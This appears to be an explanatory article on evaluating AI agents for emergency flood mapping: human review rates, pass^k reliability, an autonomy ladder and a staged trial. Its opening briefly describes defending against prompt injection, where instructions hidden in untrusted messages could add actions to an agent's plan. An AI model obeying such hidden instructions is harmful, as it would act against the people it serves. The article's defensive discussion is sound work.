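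CaMeL protects against instructions hidden in messages by keeping the program's planned steps separate from untrusted text. A resident's message could then supply an address but not add a new action. CaMeL's guarantee for each agent does not carry over when one agent calls another as a tool, which limits its protection for teams of agents.

An approver can add knowledge that the software lacks, but this depends on what they ask. In a controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. The duty officer would have found Birch Court by asking "Which home just missed the list, and by how far?" instead of a generic question like "Does this look right?"

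Some of the clearest measurements concern undo. In a benchmark called LIMBO, which Wang and colleagues cite, leading models repeated a write that was still in progress or had arrived twice in 56 to 74 percent of episodes. Attaching a unique key to every write cut the rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. In another benchmark, UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53 percent of trials. For an ambulance order, the harness would have to create the key once and reuse it for every retry.

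Some systems avoid the need to undo actions by holding them in a queue until they pass a check. A 30-second hold would give an officer time to cancel an alert with the wrong area. Once an action is released, the only remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a radio call to turn the minibus round. Compensation can fail, for instance if the driver has no signal.

### What human review costs

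An agent may save little time if a person has to check half its work, and accuracy scores don't show which agents need more checking. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how much checking 16 agent systems needed on 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, answered the question and stated its confidence as a percentage.

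Their framework, READY, accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = s × a + (1 − s) × v

where s is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and v is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target to allow for luck. They then tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on R reached the target.

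GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases, about a third more than the 29.6 percent Sonnet 5 needed. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better. By the formula, about 84 percent of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

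No clinicians reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed a value for v, that reviewers would get 90 percent right. That may be optimistic, because a confidence threshold tends to send reviewers the hardest cases. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got only 68 percent right, whereas GPT-5.4 would need about 81 percent. Fatigue could therefore lower reviewers' accuracy enough to disqualify GPT-5.4 but not Sonnet 5.

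Review rates at a single target are also a noisy way to compare systems. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen had the better confidence signal, but Qwen needed review on 61.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax. Qwen's confidence values were so bunched together that the nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values and met the target only when every case went to a person.

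A target of 76 percent is low for emergency work. At a target of 85 percent, every system sent more than 90 percent of cases to review, largely because of the method. The five-point margin raises that target to 90 percent, which is the accuracy assumed for the reviewers, so nearly every case has to go to them. Sonnet 5 had an estimated reliability of 85.6 percent with only 29.6 percent of cases sent to review, although its lower bound was 82.6 percent.

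A difference of ten percentage points in the review rate can determine whether an officer keeps up. Suppose a flood agent produces 60 route assessments an hour and the officer can review 20. If 29.6 percent are sent for review, she gets about 18 an hour and keeps up. At 39.2 percent she gets 23 or 24, so after six hours about 21 are waiting, which is more than an hour's work, and some of the roads will have flooded by then.

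Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, provide evidence of how developers limit this burden. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments. Of the deployed systems, 68 percent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An average DORA report takes 12 tool calls, which would exceed that limit.

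The survey also found that 74 percent of the systems depend mainly on human evaluation to judge the agent's quality, which doesn't mean that a person approves each action. Sixty-six percent can take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed responses in real time. Much of this experience therefore comes from work such as preparing insurance approvals, where a reviewer doesn't have to act immediately.

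Pan and colleagues recruited developers partly through their own professional networks and relied on what those developers reported in 2025. The survey shows that builders deliberately give up some capability in exchange for control, but not that ten steps is a safe limit or that the people who intervene catch the mistakes.

### Four right answers in five

A single benchmark run can't show whether an agent would give the same answer tomorrow. Pass^k, a measure that the benchmark τ-bench introduced, is the chance that k repeated runs of a task are all correct. If an agent gets c of n runs right, the estimate is

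pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent maps the same flood five times and gets it right four times. Its accuracy is 80 percent. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and only four of them avoid the failure, so the estimate for three correct runs in a row is 4/10, or 40 percent.

Cubing 0.8 gives 51 percent, which would be correct if the agent's true success rate were known to be 80 percent, but five runs can't establish that. The pass^k formula corrects for the small sample on average, but its estimate for a single task is still rough. One more success among the five runs would have raised the estimate to 100 percent, and one fewer would have lowered it to 10 percent. A useful test therefore averages pass^k over many tasks.

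The measure can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each. The first always gets eight tasks right and always fails the other two, while the second gets every task right in four of the five runs. Both are 80 percent accurate, but pass^3, the chance that three runs drawn from a task's five all succeed, is 80 percent for the first agent and 40 percent for the second. An emergency service could find the first agent's two bad tasks in testing and leave them to people, but it couldn't do the same for the second agent, which could fail on any task.

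Pass^k assumes that every run starts from the same conditions, so testers have to reset any bookings or messages between runs. It also doesn't correct for errors in the benchmark. If the reference answers ignore carers, an agent that ignores carers in every run will still get a perfect score.

### A ladder of authority for crisis mapping

Angelidis and colleagues argue that agents should earn autonomy step by step, with pass^k as one condition for giving an agent more authority. They adapt five roles for the human user into an autonomy ladder. The table adds the flood example.

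| Level and person's role | What the agent does | On the flooded night | Their view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Finds images and looks up facts, and says when no suitable image exists | Finds R-118 | Partly supports it |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a map that an analyst edits, and shows its uncertainty | Draws F-118 | Partly supports it |
| 3. Consultant | Runs several steps and stops at checkpoints | Plans routes, pausing after the flood map | Supports it for short workflows only |
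| 4. Approver | Delivers a finished product for approval | Submits the complete alert | Does not support it |
| 5. Observer | Acts without approval | Sends the alert | Supports it only for low-consequence tasks, such as screening images for cloud |

They conclude that current evidence justifies only assistive roles, the first two levels. By this standard, the agent in the flood example has too much authority, even though it can't send anything. It works through seven steps and gives the officer a finished draft, which puts it at level 4.

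The conclusion rests on missing evidence as well as bad results. None of the twelve benchmarks reports both pass^k and abstention, so no agent has formally passed even the first stage of the researchers' proposed trial. A current model might pass, but nobody has run the test, so the practical answer for an emergency service stays the same for now.

The ladder is less convincing as a single scale because cloud screening may run at level 5 while harder jobs stay at level 2. The consequence of a mistake therefore matters as much as the amount of autonomy, and it changes with the situation. Wrongly discarding one cloudy image is harmless when there are ten others, but it could leave the officer without a map if it was the only image of the east bank.

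### A staged trial

The proposed trial has five stages, and an agent that later fails moves back down.

| Stage | What happens | What the service measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | The agent repeats each task five times, including some that the data can't answer | Accuracy, pass^k, abstention, calibration and cost per correct answer |
| 2. Replay | It works on past emergencies with the images available at the time | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered, evidence validity and speed |
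| 3. Shadow running | It works during live emergencies, but nobody releases its output | Agreement with analysts, useful abstentions and time saved |
| 4. Supervised use | Its output enters the normal quality checks | How often checkers reject it and how much they correct |
| 5. Conditional autonomy | It handles low-consequence tasks alone | Continuous monitoring, with permission withdrawn if performance drifts |

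Angelidis and colleagues leave each service to set its own pass marks. Replaying past emergencies is probably the most valuable addition, because public archives already hold the dated requests, the images of the day and the finished maps, and a mistake harms nobody. Agreement with those maps is an imperfect measure, though, because an agent would lose marks for detecting water that the analysts had missed.

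To show that an agent is reliable, a service also needs more past emergencies than it may expect. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent cases, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability is 0.05^(1/n). Showing 99 percent reliability therefore takes 299 replays without a mistake. Chatrath and colleagues insist that the cases counted must match the claim, so a service that wants to know how reliable an agent will be in the next disaster has to count disasters rather than tasks. DORA's 515 tasks come from only 45 disasters, so even a perfect record on them would give a bound of about 94 percent.

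In supervised use, a low rejection rate could mean that the maps are good or that the checkers are inattentive. A service could find out which by adding a few maps with known errors and counting how many the checkers stop. It would also have to repeat parts of the trial when the product changes. Chatrath and colleagues require new runs after any material change to the agent, harness or tools. If a vendor replaced the underlying model, the earlier result would therefore no longer be valid, even if the new model were better on average.

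### Narrow automation and the cost of delay

Some services already let software act without approval. New Orleans lets a tool end certain repeat calls about a crash, and earthquake systems send warnings within seconds. Both follow fixed rules instead of choosing their own steps, so they don't seem to contradict the advice to keep agents in assistive roles.

These systems are a good reason to decide task by task how much authority software should have, but poor evidence for giving an open agent the same freedom. An agent could still help build narrow automation, for example by drafting rules that people test and approve before the next flood.

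Delay is the stronger objection. Keeping an agent in an assistive role works only if someone is there to assist, and an analyst may be three hours away at 2 a.m. Let a right map bring a benefit of 1 if it arrives now, and let H be the harm from a wrong one on the same scale. If a is the accuracy of the unreviewed map, its value is

V(now) = a − (1 − a) × H

If b is the accuracy after review and d is the share of the map's effect, good or bad, that remains after the wait, then

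V(later) = d × [b − (1 − b) × H]

Suppose that an unreviewed map is right 75 percent of the time and review raises this to 90 percent, but waiting for review halves both the benefit of a right map and the harm of a wrong one. If H is the harm of a wrong map divided by the benefit of a right one, using the map at once is better than waiting only if H is below 1.5. If no analyst is available to review it, using the map is better than having no map as long as H is below 3.

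These numbers are invented, but they show why the same map may need different checks for different decisions. If a commander uses F-118 to choose which street a crew inspects first, a mistake may waste a drive, and the crew will see for itself where the water is. She can reasonably use the map at once if it shows its time and is labelled "unreviewed". If the same map determines which road 3,000 households take, a mistake could put them in the flood, and H is far above 1.5. The agent should then send the draft to whoever can check it fastest, and a service that expects to need such alerts at 2 a.m. must have two people awake at that hour.
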